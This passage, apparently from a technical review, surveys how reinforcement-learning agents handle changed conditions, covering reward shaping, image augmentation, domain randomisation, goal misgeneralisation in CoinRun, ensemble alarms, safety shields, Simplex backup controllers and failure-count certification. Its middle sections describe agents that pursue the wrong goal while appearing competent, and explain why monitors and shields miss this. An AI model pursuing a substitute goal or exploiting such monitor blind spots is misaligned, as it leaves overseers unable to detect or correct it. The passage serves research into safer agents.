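In a further experiment, most of the improvement on tasks with misleading descriptions came from including such descriptions in training. The ordinary model handled 18.8 per cent of these tasks. Training on only observation and action disturbances raised this to 23.0 per cent, and including misleading descriptions in a training set of the same size raised it to 30.3 per cent.

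The reported uncertainty covers only the choice of test tasks, not differences between training runs, so repeating the training could give somewhat different gains. Zhou and colleagues also do not establish whether the method works on larger models. Size alone did not solve the problem in one family of tool-using models, where the loss from runtime errors was 29.6 points with 8 billion parameters and 39.6 with 32 billion.

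## What reward shaping and data augmentation cost and achieve

Suppose an agent can reach its goal by a short route or a safe one. The short route pays 10, but with probability p the agent slips, falls and gets −10 instead. The expected return of the short route is therefore

10(1 − p) − 10p = 10 − 20p.

The safe route always yields a reward of 8. On the training floor p is 0.02, so the short route is worth 9.6 and the agent learns to take it. If the floor later becomes wet and p rises to 0.3, the short route is worth only 4.

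Potential-based shaping cannot change this choice, because it lowers the return of both routes by the same amount. Image augmentation does not change it either, because recolouring pictures of the floor does not alter the rate of falls in the data, which is about 2 in every 100 trips.

A penalty of 3 for taking the short route makes the agent switch to the safe route, because it cuts the short route's value in training to 6.6. Training with p drawn uniformly from 0 to 0.4 also makes the agent switch, because the short route is then worth 6 on average. In both cases, the agent then earns 1.6 less on the training floor and 4 more on the wet one. The loss on the training floor is much like the transfer tax in the computing-resources tests. Switching raises the average return if more than about 29 per cent of floors are wet.

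Any penalty above 1.6 works, but the designer has to know which route is dangerous. With randomisation the agent learns this in training, but the designer needs a simulator with an adjustable floor and has to vary p over a wide enough range. If p varied only between 0 and 0.15, the short route would average 8.5 and the agent would still take it.

### Searching for a reward with GERS

A designer who does not know where the danger lies can let an algorithm search for suitable rewards and penalties. Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced such a method, GERS, and compared it directly with domain randomisation. GERS adds a weighted sum of the agent's observations and actions to the original reward:

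r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + ν · φ(s, a).

Here φ lists the observation and action values, rescaled to similar sizes, and ν holds a weight between −5 and 5 for each. Hopper, the one-legged robot, has 11 observation values and 3 action values, so there are 14 weights to search over. A negative weight on forward speed would favour slower hopping. The added terms are not differences in a potential function, so they can change which policy is best.

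The search begins with a policy that PPO has trained for 30 million steps on the default robot with the original reward. CMA-ES, an evolution strategy, generates 60 sets of weights. For each set, PPO trains a copy of the policy for another 81,920 steps, still on the default robot. Each resulting policy runs for 100 episodes, spread over 25 robots with altered physics, and is scored on the original reward. CMA-ES then shifts the next sets towards the weights that produced high scores, and the best of the 60 policies becomes the starting point for the next round. The full search has 100 rounds.

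On three of the four tasks, the experimenters multiplied torso mass and floor friction by factors between 0.1 and 3. On the fourth, an inverted pendulum, they altered mass and gravity. For comparison, they trained PPO with domain randomisation for 50 million steps on the same 25 altered robots plus the default one. They tested every policy on 100 other altered robots. The table gives mean returns and standard deviations over five training runs.

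| Task | PPO, default robot only | Domain randomisation | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 ± 83 | 907 ± 39 | 927 ± 49 |
| Hopper | 622 ± 125 | 1,260 ± 298 | 1,674 ± 177 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 ± 1,462 | 4,956 ± 1,759 | 3,992 ± 619 |
| Ant | 2,155 ± 456 | 2,741 ± 511 | 2,566 ± 373 |

GERS had a higher average than plain PPO on all four tasks, by 19 per cent on Ant and 169 per cent on Hopper. It did better than domain randomisation on the pendulum and Hopper but worse on HalfCheetah and Ant.

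None of these differences is statistically significant by the paper's own standard, which no result could have met. Usaratniwart and colleagues required a p-value below 0.00625 because they made eight comparisons, but with five runs per method their test cannot produce a value below 0.0079. The comparison of GERS with PPO reached that minimum on the pendulum and Hopper, which means every GERS run beat every PPO run. The improvement over PPO on those two tasks is therefore fairly convincing. The evidence that GERS and randomisation differ is much weaker, with p-values of 0.016 on Hopper, 0.55 on HalfCheetah and 1.0 on Ant.

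### What ten times the training buys

At full length, the search takes

100 rounds × 60 policies × 81,920 steps = 491,520,000 steps.

Pretraining brings the total to about 522 million steps, more than ten times the 50 million for randomisation. The pendulum search took fewer steps because it stopped early, once the scores no longer improved. Scoring the policies adds 600,000 episodes. HalfCheetah's episodes always last 1,000 steps, so scoring on that task takes another 600 million steps, although these need less computation because they involve no learning.

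The search need not take ten times as long, because the 60 policies in a round can train at the same time. With enough processors, the waiting time, excluding scoring, corresponds to 30 million steps of pretraining and about 8 million of search, which is less than the 50 million steps of randomisation.

GERS requires extra computation but needs much less information about the altered environments than domain randomisation does. It uses only the agent's scores in them, whereas domain randomisation learns from trajectories, the full record of states, actions and rewards in each episode. Usaratniwart and colleagues give the example of an agent that looks for weaknesses in computer networks. Its developer can train it on a private test network. A client may refuse to reveal what happens inside a copy of its own system, but might still be willing to report how well the agent did.

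That client would have to run up to 600,000 episodes, many of them with half-trained policies. That is too many to run on physical machines. A real HalfCheetah, moving at the simulated robot's 20 steps a second, would need almost a year of continuous operation. GERS therefore suits cases where someone else owns a fast simulator and will share only its scores.

Agents trained with Liu and colleagues' fitted shaping potential reached a given return in fewer steps than agents trained without it. However, the potential is meant to protect against errors in the training reward, not changes to the robot.

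### How much of the gain comes from the reward

GERS also selects policies, which might explain some of its success. PPO runs differ by chance even when they use the same reward, so repeatedly keeping whichever of 60 policies performs best on altered robots could improve robustness even with a fixed reward. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the search with a fixed reward. Without that test, the results support the whole procedure but do not show how much the reward shaping contributes.

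The weights are also hard to interpret, so an engineer could not simply read the final set as a list of dangerous behaviours. CMA-ES never converged on one set, probably because 81,920 steps are too few to show what a policy would eventually learn from a given reward. Longer training would make the scores more accurate, but it might also fit the policies more closely to the default robot.

Further tests raised the physical parameters to as much as 4.5 times their defaults. GERS policies mostly kept high returns when one parameter exceeded 3 and the other stayed in range, but returns dropped sharply when both went far beyond 3. All four tasks give frequent rewards, so the study provides no evidence about tasks with a reward only at the end.

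### Shaping and randomisation on real robots

Two studies tested both reward shaping and data augmentation on real machines, but neither compared them directly. In *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy for Quadrotor Control?*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a policy in simulation to fly a small four-rotor drone, then measured how far the real drone strayed from a figure-of-eight path. In simulation, a policy can switch from full thrust to none in a single step, which real motors cannot do, so the researchers added to the reward a smoothness term that was larger when consecutive commands were similar.

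The results depended heavily on the form and weight of that smoothness term. At a maximum path speed of 2.5 metres a second, rewarding similar commands gave an average error of 5.1 centimetres, while penalising large commands gave 11.0. Policies trained to limit acceleration or its rate of change failed at that speed. When the smoothness term had 0.2 times the weight of the task reward, some fast flights failed, while large weights made the drone less agile and less accurate. The researchers chose 0.4.

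They kept the smoothness term while testing domain randomisation on four physical parameters, one at a time. In some tests the simulator used carefully measured values, and in others one value was 30 per cent too high. These are the average errors in centimetres on a path with a top speed of 1.6 metres a second:

| Parameter | Measured value | Measured, ±10% | Measured, ±30% | 30% too high | 30% too high, ±30% |
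|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 2.8 | 4.1 | 6.6 | failed | failed |
| Inertia | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Motor response time | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Thrust coefficient | 2.8 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 10.7 | 3.5 |

Randomising a correctly measured parameter increased the error every time. Randomisation clearly helped only when the thrust coefficient was wrong, where it cut the error from 10.7 centimetres to 3.5. It did not help when the mass was wrong, even though the range, 0.91 to 1.69 times the true mass, included the true value. Chen and colleagues flew only one policy per setting, so the smaller differences in the table may not be reliable.

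*DrEureka* (2024) used the language model GPT-4 to write the rewards and choose the randomisation ranges for a four-legged robot that had to walk forward at 2 metres a second. When GPT-4 was not prompted to include safety terms, the simulated robot reached 1.83 metres a second while dragging its hip and three of its feet on the ground, and the real robot fell on its face at the starting line. When GPT-4 was prompted for stability and smoothness, the robot was slower in simulation, at 1.70 metres a second, but the real robot walked at 1.21 metres a second.

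Adding randomisation to the safer reward raised the average real-world speed to 1.66 metres a second. To set the randomisation ranges, the system first ran the trained policy in simulation, changing one parameter at a time, and recorded the values at which the policy still succeeded. GPT-4 then chose ranges within those limits. When GPT-4 chose ranges without the limits, 15 of 16 policies moved dangerously, often triggering the motors' power protection, and the average speed was only 0.09 metres a second.

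The safer reward therefore made a large difference without randomisation, and adding randomisation improved the results further. However, the experiment did not test the original reward with randomisation. Varied friction and random pushes might have discouraged the dragging gait without any safety terms, so the results cannot show whether the robot needed both the safer reward and randomisation.

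### When measurement is cheaper than a wide range

Measuring the robot first, as Lee advises, can sometimes avoid much of the downside of randomisation. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, tested this with a simulated pendulum that stood in for a real one. Its mass was 2.0 and its length 1.5, but the engineer's initial guess for both was 1.0. They trained SAC policies in a second simulator and tested them on the "real" pendulum. Returns on this task are negative, and values closer to zero are better.

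A policy trained on the initial guess of mass and length achieved a return of −771. Randomising both parameters over every plausible value, from 0.3 to 3.0, gave −749, which was not a reliable improvement even though the range contained the true values. The researchers estimated both parameters from ten short trials with random torques, and a policy trained on those estimates alone achieved −344. Randomising the parameters by up to 50 per cent either side of these estimates lowered the return by 165 to 198.

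These conditions favoured measurement because both simulators used the same equations and only two numbers, mass and length, were unknown. Estimating them cannot reproduce loose gears or a delay that the simulator leaves out, and Rizvi and Tomar expect randomisation to be more useful in those cases. Randomisation did help when the true pendulum was further from the initial guess and they had no measurements. Policies trained on the wide ranges may also have needed more than the 75,000 training steps that every policy received.

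Results from legged robots also suggest that the need for randomisation depends on the rest of the design. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020), policies for a four-legged robot transferred from simulation to reality without randomisation, but transfer failed under certain other design choices even when randomisation was used. The paper recommends randomising only when tests between simulators reveal a specific need.

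*Robust Reinforcement Learning-Based Locomotion for Resource-Constrained Quadrupeds with Exteroceptive Sensing* (2025) reports that a robot learned faster and earned more reward in training when the experimenters reduced the randomisation. Part of this difference comes from the easier training conditions, so it does not measure how much worse the heavily randomised policy would perform on a normal robot. Rizvi and Tomar tested every policy on the same pendulum, so their returns are more informative.

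Computing time has become a smaller obstacle. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) describes training walking policies for two humanoid robots in 15 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, with randomised dynamics, rough ground and random pushes. The method runs thousands of simulations at once and uses deliberately simple rewards. For tasks like these, building an accurate simulator and choosing the randomisation ranges may take longer than the training.

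### The cost of varied images

Observation augmentation needs the least access of the three remedies. It works on finished images, so it requires no control over the simulator, as Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*. Visual domain randomisation does require that control because it changes how the simulator draws the scene, but this makes it easier to preserve details the task depends on. The designer can recolour the table and leave the red target alone, whereas a transformation of the whole image might recolour both.

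Mozifian and colleagues tested data augmentation and randomisation separately and together on simulated robot arms and found that both helped in unfamiliar scenes. They also added a training objective that encourages the policy to represent scenes with the same consequences in similar ways. On a real arm, the policy trained with this objective touched its target in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 5 of 10 for DrQ, which had both augmentation and randomisation. Ten attempts each are too few to establish that the objective caused the difference.

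More visual variety can make the task harder to learn. *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates this with DQN on an image-based cart-pole task. Randomising the background over a small range of colours slowed learning, and a larger range also lowered the agent's performance. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) reports that strong augmentation can make learning slow and unstable.

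Hansen and Wang's method trains the policy only on ordinary images. A separate objective trains the shared image-processing network to represent an altered image almost the same way as the original. This reduces the interference with learning but adds network updates. Augmentation can also slow each training step. In *RL-ViGen* (2023), the methods that blended in extra pictures ran more slowly than DrQ-v2, which only shifts images.

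Altering stored transitions could in principle extend data augmentation from changes in appearance to changes in dynamics. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that this is difficult because the alterations must be large enough to represent different dynamics but small enough to remain physically possible. For example, changing the next position of a robot's foot might put the foot inside the floor.

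### The three remedies compared

The table summarises the main differences. Its first column concerns penalties and other rewards that can change the best policy, not potential-based shaping.

| | Reward shaping | Observation augmentation | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | Which behaviour will be risky after the change; GERS replaces this with scores | Which changes to an image leave the right action the same | Which physical or visual settings may vary, and how far |
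| Access needed | The training reward; for GERS, also scores from altered environments | The agent's observations | An adjustable simulator and full trajectories from it |
| Computation | Almost none extra for a fixed penalty; over ten times the training steps of randomisation for GERS | Extra image processing, and sometimes slower learning | New experience under many settings, and often longer training |
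| Nominal loss | Small to severe, depending on the weight | Often none with mild changes; strong ones can prevent learning | Small to large, usually growing with the range |
| Shifts covered | Those in which the penalised behaviour becomes costly | Changes in appearance that resemble the transformations | Changes that the simulator can represent, mainly within the range |
| Typical failure | The penalty is too large or discourages the wrong behaviour | The transformation hides useful information, or the dynamics change | The policy is too cautious, or reality differs in a way the simulator omits |

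There is little direct evidence for choosing between the columns. GERS appears to be the only study that compares learned reward shaping with domain randomisation under the same changes in dynamics. Mozifian and colleagues compare augmentation with randomisation, but only for changes in appearance. Rahman and Xue (2022), in *Robust Policy Optimization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that a version of PPO with more random actions often beat two augmentation methods. However, they compared the methods on the training tasks, so the result provides little evidence about robustness to a shift.

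No published study seems to compare reward shaping with observation augmentation on the same task under the same shift. A test that changed only the floor's friction or only its colour would be rather one-sided, because recoloured images cannot teach an agent about slipping, and a penalty for risky steps cannot teach it to recognise a repainted floor. A fairer test would give a camera-guided robot both a heavier load and different lighting, and would ideally include a policy trained with both methods.

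## Controlling an agent that may meet unfamiliar conditions

Reward shaping, augmentation and randomisation each cover only some changes, so a deployed agent may still meet conditions its training did not prepare it for. Engineers can limit the damage from outside the policy by having the agent call a human, overruling individual actions or handing control to another program. Which method works depends on how the agent fails. If a walking robot loses its skill on ice, it slows, stumbles or falls, and a simple monitor of its speed and posture would detect this. The same monitor would not detect goal misgeneralisation, because the agent still moves smoothly but towards the wrong goal.

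### The coin that moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) were the first to demonstrate this failure in deep reinforcement learning, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a platform game that generates a new level for every episode. The agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10, the only reward in the game. The researchers trained agents with PPO on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them on levels where it was in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

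These agents had a correct reward, unlike the boat that circled in a lagoon, but "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same amount in every training level. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agents missed it far less often, and more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20 per cent of each level could cope with coins anywhere.

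Langosco and colleagues also found that PPO's value estimates were much higher near the end of the level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no clear difference to them. The policy had learned a slightly different goal. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases, although the value estimates were highest just in front of it. An operator who used those estimates to infer the agent's goal would have been misled.

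A formal test in a small gridworld shows that competence is a poor safety check, because an agent can competently pursue the wrong goal. The test estimates the probability that an agent is goal-directed by comparing how likely its path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how likely that path would be under a policy with no goal. The probability was 7 per cent for a policy that got stuck, and 99.99 per cent both for a policy that reached the real goal and for one that went to the goal's old location. Only the reward distinguished the last two, and often nobody measures a deployed agent's reward.

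### Later work on wrong goals

The share of training levels that must break the usual pattern varies between games, so two per cent is not a general threshold. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. With ordinary domain randomisation, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless at least about 10 per cent of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. In another game, where a dish usually marked the cheese, it was enough for 1 per cent of levels to separate the two.

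Rare exceptions have little effect on training because it maximises average return. If the cheese is worth 1 and lies outside the corner in 2 per cent of levels, a mouse that always runs to the corner can still average 0.98. Training that stops within 0.05 of the best possible return can therefore produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead trained agents to minimise the worst-case regret, where regret is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 whenever it misses reachable cheese, so an adversary that selects high-regret levels makes these levels much more common in training. They prove that a policy within ε of the best worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return for any mix of the levels, provided it can observe the whole level.

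The practical algorithms fell short of this guarantee but mostly beat randomisation. In the corner game, they all worked when only 1 per cent of levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a third game, with keys and chests, one algorithm did worse than randomisation because it estimated the best achievable return from the agent's own attempts, which were rarely good in the unusual levels. The method also needs a correct reward in those levels and some way to find or create them.

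An agent that learns the wrong goal may still behave predictably. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used PPO to train 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross. Most agents were trained on one object and then another. Each agent was tested on 276 pairs of objects, and one score per object predicted which of two the agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs. Goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second. Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find yellow lines favoured colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Engineers would therefore have to test each agent, including in cases where the intended goal conflicts with a likely substitute.

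One option is to use a policy that is simple enough to read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a decision-tree policy trained on a grid whose goal and lava never moved. Reading the tree showed that the agent had learned that one layout and not the general task. Another option is to let the agent keep learning. *CoinRun* (2023) reports on an agent that continued to learn in levels where the coins had been moved, without any reward information in those levels. It turned back for a coin in a situation where a standard agent stayed stuck.

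### Detecting danger and asking for help

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tested two safeguards against performance loss on unseen maps. Each gridworld map was 5 by 5, with one goal and one lava cell. After training on 1,000 maps, a plain DQN agent still walked into the lava on some new ones.

One safeguard was an ensemble of nine DQNs, trained separately from different starting weights. The agent averaged their Q-values before choosing an action. The other was a blocking classifier, which learned from training records which actions led into lava. If the classifier's danger estimate for an action exceeded a threshold, the agent had to try its next-best action, and if every action exceeded the threshold, the episode ended. Both safeguards reduced catastrophes significantly. But with more than 100 training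 maps, the classifier also reduced the number of maps solved, possibly because it blocked safe moves.

The researchers then used a simplified CoinRun in which lava was the only danger and the coin stayed on the right. Combining five PPO agents did not significantly reduce falls. In the gridworld, a bad move puts the agent in lava on the next step, but in CoinRun the agent lands in lava several steps after it jumps and cannot change course in mid-air. A blocker that detects only the last step before a catastrophe would therefore act too late.

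The ensemble still worked as an alarm. Kenton and colleagues combined the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the five value estimates into a score,

U = αμ + βσ,

and imagined calling a human when it crossed a threshold. After training on ten levels, including σ improved predictions of a fall one step ahead. It helped less ten steps ahead, or after training on 25 levels. One step before a fall the agent may already be in the air, so the alarm gained most from σ when a human could do least.

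Disagreement within an ensemble is also a poor guide to goal misgeneralisation. Suppose five networks estimate the value of running right as 8.8, 8.9, 9.0, 9.1 and 9.2. Their standard deviation is only about 0.14, yet if the coin is behind the agent, running right earns 0. The standard deviation measures only how much the networks differ from each other, so it misses an error they all share. Different starting weights cause some random differences, but all five networks learned from levels with the coin at the end, and networks of the same kind tend to learn the same easy cue. Langosco and colleagues found the same wrong goals across repeated training runs, so an ensemble of their agents would probably have agreed on running past the coin.

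Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let an agent ask for help in CoinRun levels where the coin had been moved. A second agent, trained on moved coins, stood in for a human expert. Depending on the method, the first agent asked for help when its action probabilities indicated uncertainty, or when an anomaly detector flagged the screen or the network's internal representation of it as unusual. Every method did better than no help, but none did better than asking equally often at random times. Agents that relied on action uncertainty mostly asked at the far wall, after they had missed the coin.

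To find out why, the researchers trained rules for requesting help on the altered game itself. A rule that received the screen image triggered requests in 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A rule that received only the first agent's internal description triggered requests less often with the coin present (6.1 per cent of steps) than without it (13.4 per cent), and tended to do so near ledges. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the network does not represent the coin at all. If so, no alarm that relies on the network's internal state could detect that the coin has moved.

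The problem extends beyond this game. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) compared 23 methods, across 19 environments, for deciding when to hand control to an expert. No method was consistently best, and a large gap remained between their results and the best possible ones.

### Checking each action with a shield

A shield needs no estimate of how unfamiliar a situation is, because it checks what the proposed action could lead to. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common form. The designer supplies a model that lists F(s, a), all the states that could follow action a in state s. The designer also supplies a fallback controller and the set of states from which it can always keep the agent safe. The agent then executes

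- a, if every state in F(s, a) is in the safe set
- a fallback action otherwise.

An agent that starts in the safe set will never leave it. This guarantee holds for any policy, provided that the model includes every possible transition, the fallback controller is safe and the agent knows its current state.

A basic shield intervenes only when the next action is unsafe, which can leave the agent stuck. Jin and colleagues' version checks the next few steps. If the policy would become unsafe within them, the program copies the agent's Q-values for nearby states, simulates moves there with the safety check switched on, and updates the copy. The agent then acts on the updated values. They used Dyna-Q, which is model-based, but the basic shield also works with model-free agents.

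In one experiment, an agent trained in a small gridworld met new obstacles across its usual path. Without a shield, the agent hit them. With a basic shield that replaced unsafe moves with "stop", it stayed safe but never reached the goal. Looking one step further ahead produced routes about 6 per cent longer than the shortest. Looking two steps ahead reduced this to about 5 per cent, but raised the computing time from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds per move.

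In these tests, the shield's map already included the new obstacles, and only the policy was out of date. If the map had also been out of date, the shield would have allowed the collision.

Shields based on probabilities have the same weakness. The method in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a model to compute the risk of every action in every state, and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold, such as 1 per cent. Suppose a step beside a ledge has a 0.5 per cent risk of a fall on a dry floor and 3 per cent on a wet one. A shield whose model assumes a dry floor still uses 0.5 per cent after the floor gets wet, so it allows the step.

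Some shields update their models. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the transition probabilities while the agent learns, but assumes that they stay constant and that the designer knows which transitions are possible. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) deals with changed dynamics. Its predictions of the next state after a shift were about as accurate as those of a predictor given information about the hidden parameters. As with Rapid Motor Adaptation, though, the agent may take a dangerous step before it has inferred the change.

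### A shield that learns the cost

*ProSh* (Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) replaces the model with a learned estimate of cost, a number that the environment returns for unsafe events. A network called the backup critic estimates Q_b(s, a), the lowest expected future cost that the agent can achieve after taking action a in state s. The agent also has a budget x, the expected cost it may still incur. If the policy's proposed actions would exceed the budget, the shield mixes them with the action that has the lowest estimated Q_b.

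For example, suppose the budget is 10, the proposed action has an expected cost of 16 and the safest action has an expected cost of 4. The shield gives the safest action a probability of

λ = (16 − 10) / (16 − 4) = 0.5,

which brings the expected cost down to exactly 10.

The guarantee is that, if the starting budget x₀ is at least the critic's lowest cost estimate for the starting state,

expected cost ≤ x₀ + 2Δ / (1 − γ),

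where γ is the discount factor for costs and Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions. With γ = 0.99, the second term is 200Δ, so an error of just 0.05 adds 10 to the bound and doubles a budget of 10. The bound also limits only the average cost, so a single episode can cost much more.

The longer version, *ProSh* (2025), reports tests on six simulated tasks with three training runs each. The cost stayed under the limit throughout training on two running tasks, and after a few steps on two circling tasks. On two tasks with hazards to avoid, the average cost was below the limit, but the spread between runs extended above it. The only algorithm that was consistently safe on those two tasks earned very little reward.

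These experiments did not change the dynamics after training. If a floor becomes slippery, the true costs change while the critic's estimates stay the same, so Δ grows. The inequality still holds but may permit a very high cost, and an engineer cannot calculate the new Δ without knowing the new costs. ProSh does not need a model of the environment, but its guarantee still depends on the critic being accurate in the current conditions.

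### Switching to a simpler controller

Engineers can also keep a second controller ready to take over. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor switches from the learned policy to a backup controller that engineers have verified in advance. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the two controllers need not provide equivalent functions, so the backup can be much less capable than the policy.

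The monitor has to switch to the backup before an accident becomes unavoidable. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety rule, and recoverable if the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely from there. A car moving at high speed towards a wall one metre away is in an admissible state but not a recoverable one. A common rule is to shrink the set of recoverable states by the furthest the system can move in one time step, and to switch as soon as the system leaves this smaller set.

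Suppose a wheeled robot travels towards a wall at its top speed of 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can cover 0.2 metres between checks, so the backup must start braking once the wall is less than 1.2 metres away.

For more complicated systems, the monitor can compute the reachable set, which contains every position the system could reach within a short time. In the vehicle study, the monitor switches controllers if this set overlaps an obstacle or another vehicle's reachable set. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) instead uses a mathematical boundary around the safe states. In tests on a small power grid, its monitor switched only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable, and it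 kept the grid safe even when attackers manipulated the neural controller's inputs. The method relied on hand-written equations for the grid.

The backup controller does not always need to be verified in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes designs that keep computing safe trajectories during operation, so the system can return to the latest one at any time. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that run-time checks can keep a system safe even if both the main and backup controllers sometimes give unsafe commands.

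In the traditional design, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to the neural controller and to retrain it after an unsafe command. This limits the performance lost to each switch, but retraining changes a policy that someone may already have audited.

### Whether a safe envelope is enough

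Together, the monitor and the backup form an envelope around the policy. The argument that an unreliable policy is acceptable inside a reliable envelope has four premises:

1. Engineers can describe every unacceptable outcome as a set of states to avoid.
2. The monitor's model never underestimates how close the system is to those states.
3. The backup can keep the system out of those states whenever it takes over.
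4. The system still performs well enough to be worth using.

If all four hold, the policy's remaining mistakes only reduce performance, and nobody has to prove anything about the neural network. This helps because a braking rule is much easier to verify than a network with millions of weights.

Unsafe states are fairly easy to define for collisions but much harder to define for wrong goals. A shield could keep the CoinRun agent out of the lava while the agent still went to the wrong end of the level. A hospital robot could deliver medicine to the wrong ward without touching anything on the way. Engineers could add that mistake to the list of unsafe states, but only if they had thought of it. Langosco and colleagues warn that a capable agent with a wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, but the shield blocks only the states on the list.

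The monitor's model can also fail at the same time as the policy. If the floor gets wet and the robot can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it needs 2 metres to stop. With the old switching distance, braking might start just 1 metre from the wall, and the robot would hit it at about 1.4 metres per second. The wet floor may well be what caused the policy to fail, so the envelope can fail while the robot is relying on it.

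Designing for the wet floor from the start would solve this, but the backup would then have to intervene 2.2 metres from every wall, even when the floor is dry. Moving obstacles require more caution. Jin and colleagues note that an obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, more than half the cells in their grids. A shield that avoided all those cells might leave the agent no route to its goal.

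Some systems also lack a simple safe action. A wheeled robot can usually stop, but a drone cannot safely switch off its motors in flight, and a two-legged robot may fall if it freezes in mid-stride. A simple controller can also be unsafe, as the scaling rule's violations on bursty traffic showed.

The argument is therefore most convincing for physical dangers that engineers can define and model with a reasonable margin, such as a slow robot hitting a wall. It is weak for goal misgeneralisation, unless the wrong goal leads through a state on the list. Engineers can reduce the risk from an outdated model by comparing its predictions with what happens, and widening the margin if the robot brakes more slowly than expected. But the warning comes too late if the robot first brakes on the wet floor when it is 1 metre from the wall.

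## What can be certified about a learned policy

Shields and backup controllers limit what a policy can do, but their guarantees depend on a model of the current conditions. Engineers may also want a guarantee about the policy itself before they deploy it. "Certified" can mean that a policy has a mathematical certificate, which is a proof or statistical bound on its behaviour under stated assumptions. It can also refer to regulatory certification, in which an authority allows a product into use based on evidence about its design, testing and maintenance. A mathematical certificate can be part of that evidence, but a policy with a valid certificate can still be unfit for approval, for example because the certificate holds only for dry floors and the product will also be used on wet ones.

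### Counting failures

The simplest way to certify a policy is to run it many times and count the failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 runs without a failure, because 0.999²⁹⁹⁵ is just under 0.05. If one run fails, the number required rises to about 4,740.

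Certifying a policy from test runs works for a network of any size and does not require access to its weights. It assumes that the runs are independent and that the conditions in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the tests.

In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) designed a test of this kind for buyers who can query a supplier's policy but not inspect it. A run fails if the agent does not complete its task or if its safety cost exceeds a budget. Checking only task completion would have missed most failures on one task with a four-legged robot. There, a policy trained with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, failed the task in only 1.5 per cent of runs but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8 per cent.

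If a policy fails k times in n runs, the upper bound on its failure rate is the rate p at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ. The researchers ran each policy 10,000 times per condition and required an upper bound of at most 5 per cent. To have 90 per cent confidence that a policy's bounds held in all nine conditions at once, they set δ to one ninth of 10 per cent. In one condition, a simulated car trained with a version of TRPO that limits safety costs failed in 460 of its 10,000 runs. Its upper bound was 5.1 per cent, so it did not pass. It would have passed, with a bound of about 4.9 per cent, if they had tested only that condition.

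The same runs say very little about average reward. For a total reward that must lie between a and b, Hoeffding's inequality gives

true average ≥ measured average − (b − a) · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The car's measured average score was about 23, but the guaranteed average was −277. This margin of 300 implies that the range of possible scores, b − a, was about 20,000, and reducing the margin to 3 would take 100 million runs. Failure counts give much tighter bounds because each run can only score 0 or 1.

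### How a small shift weakens a test result

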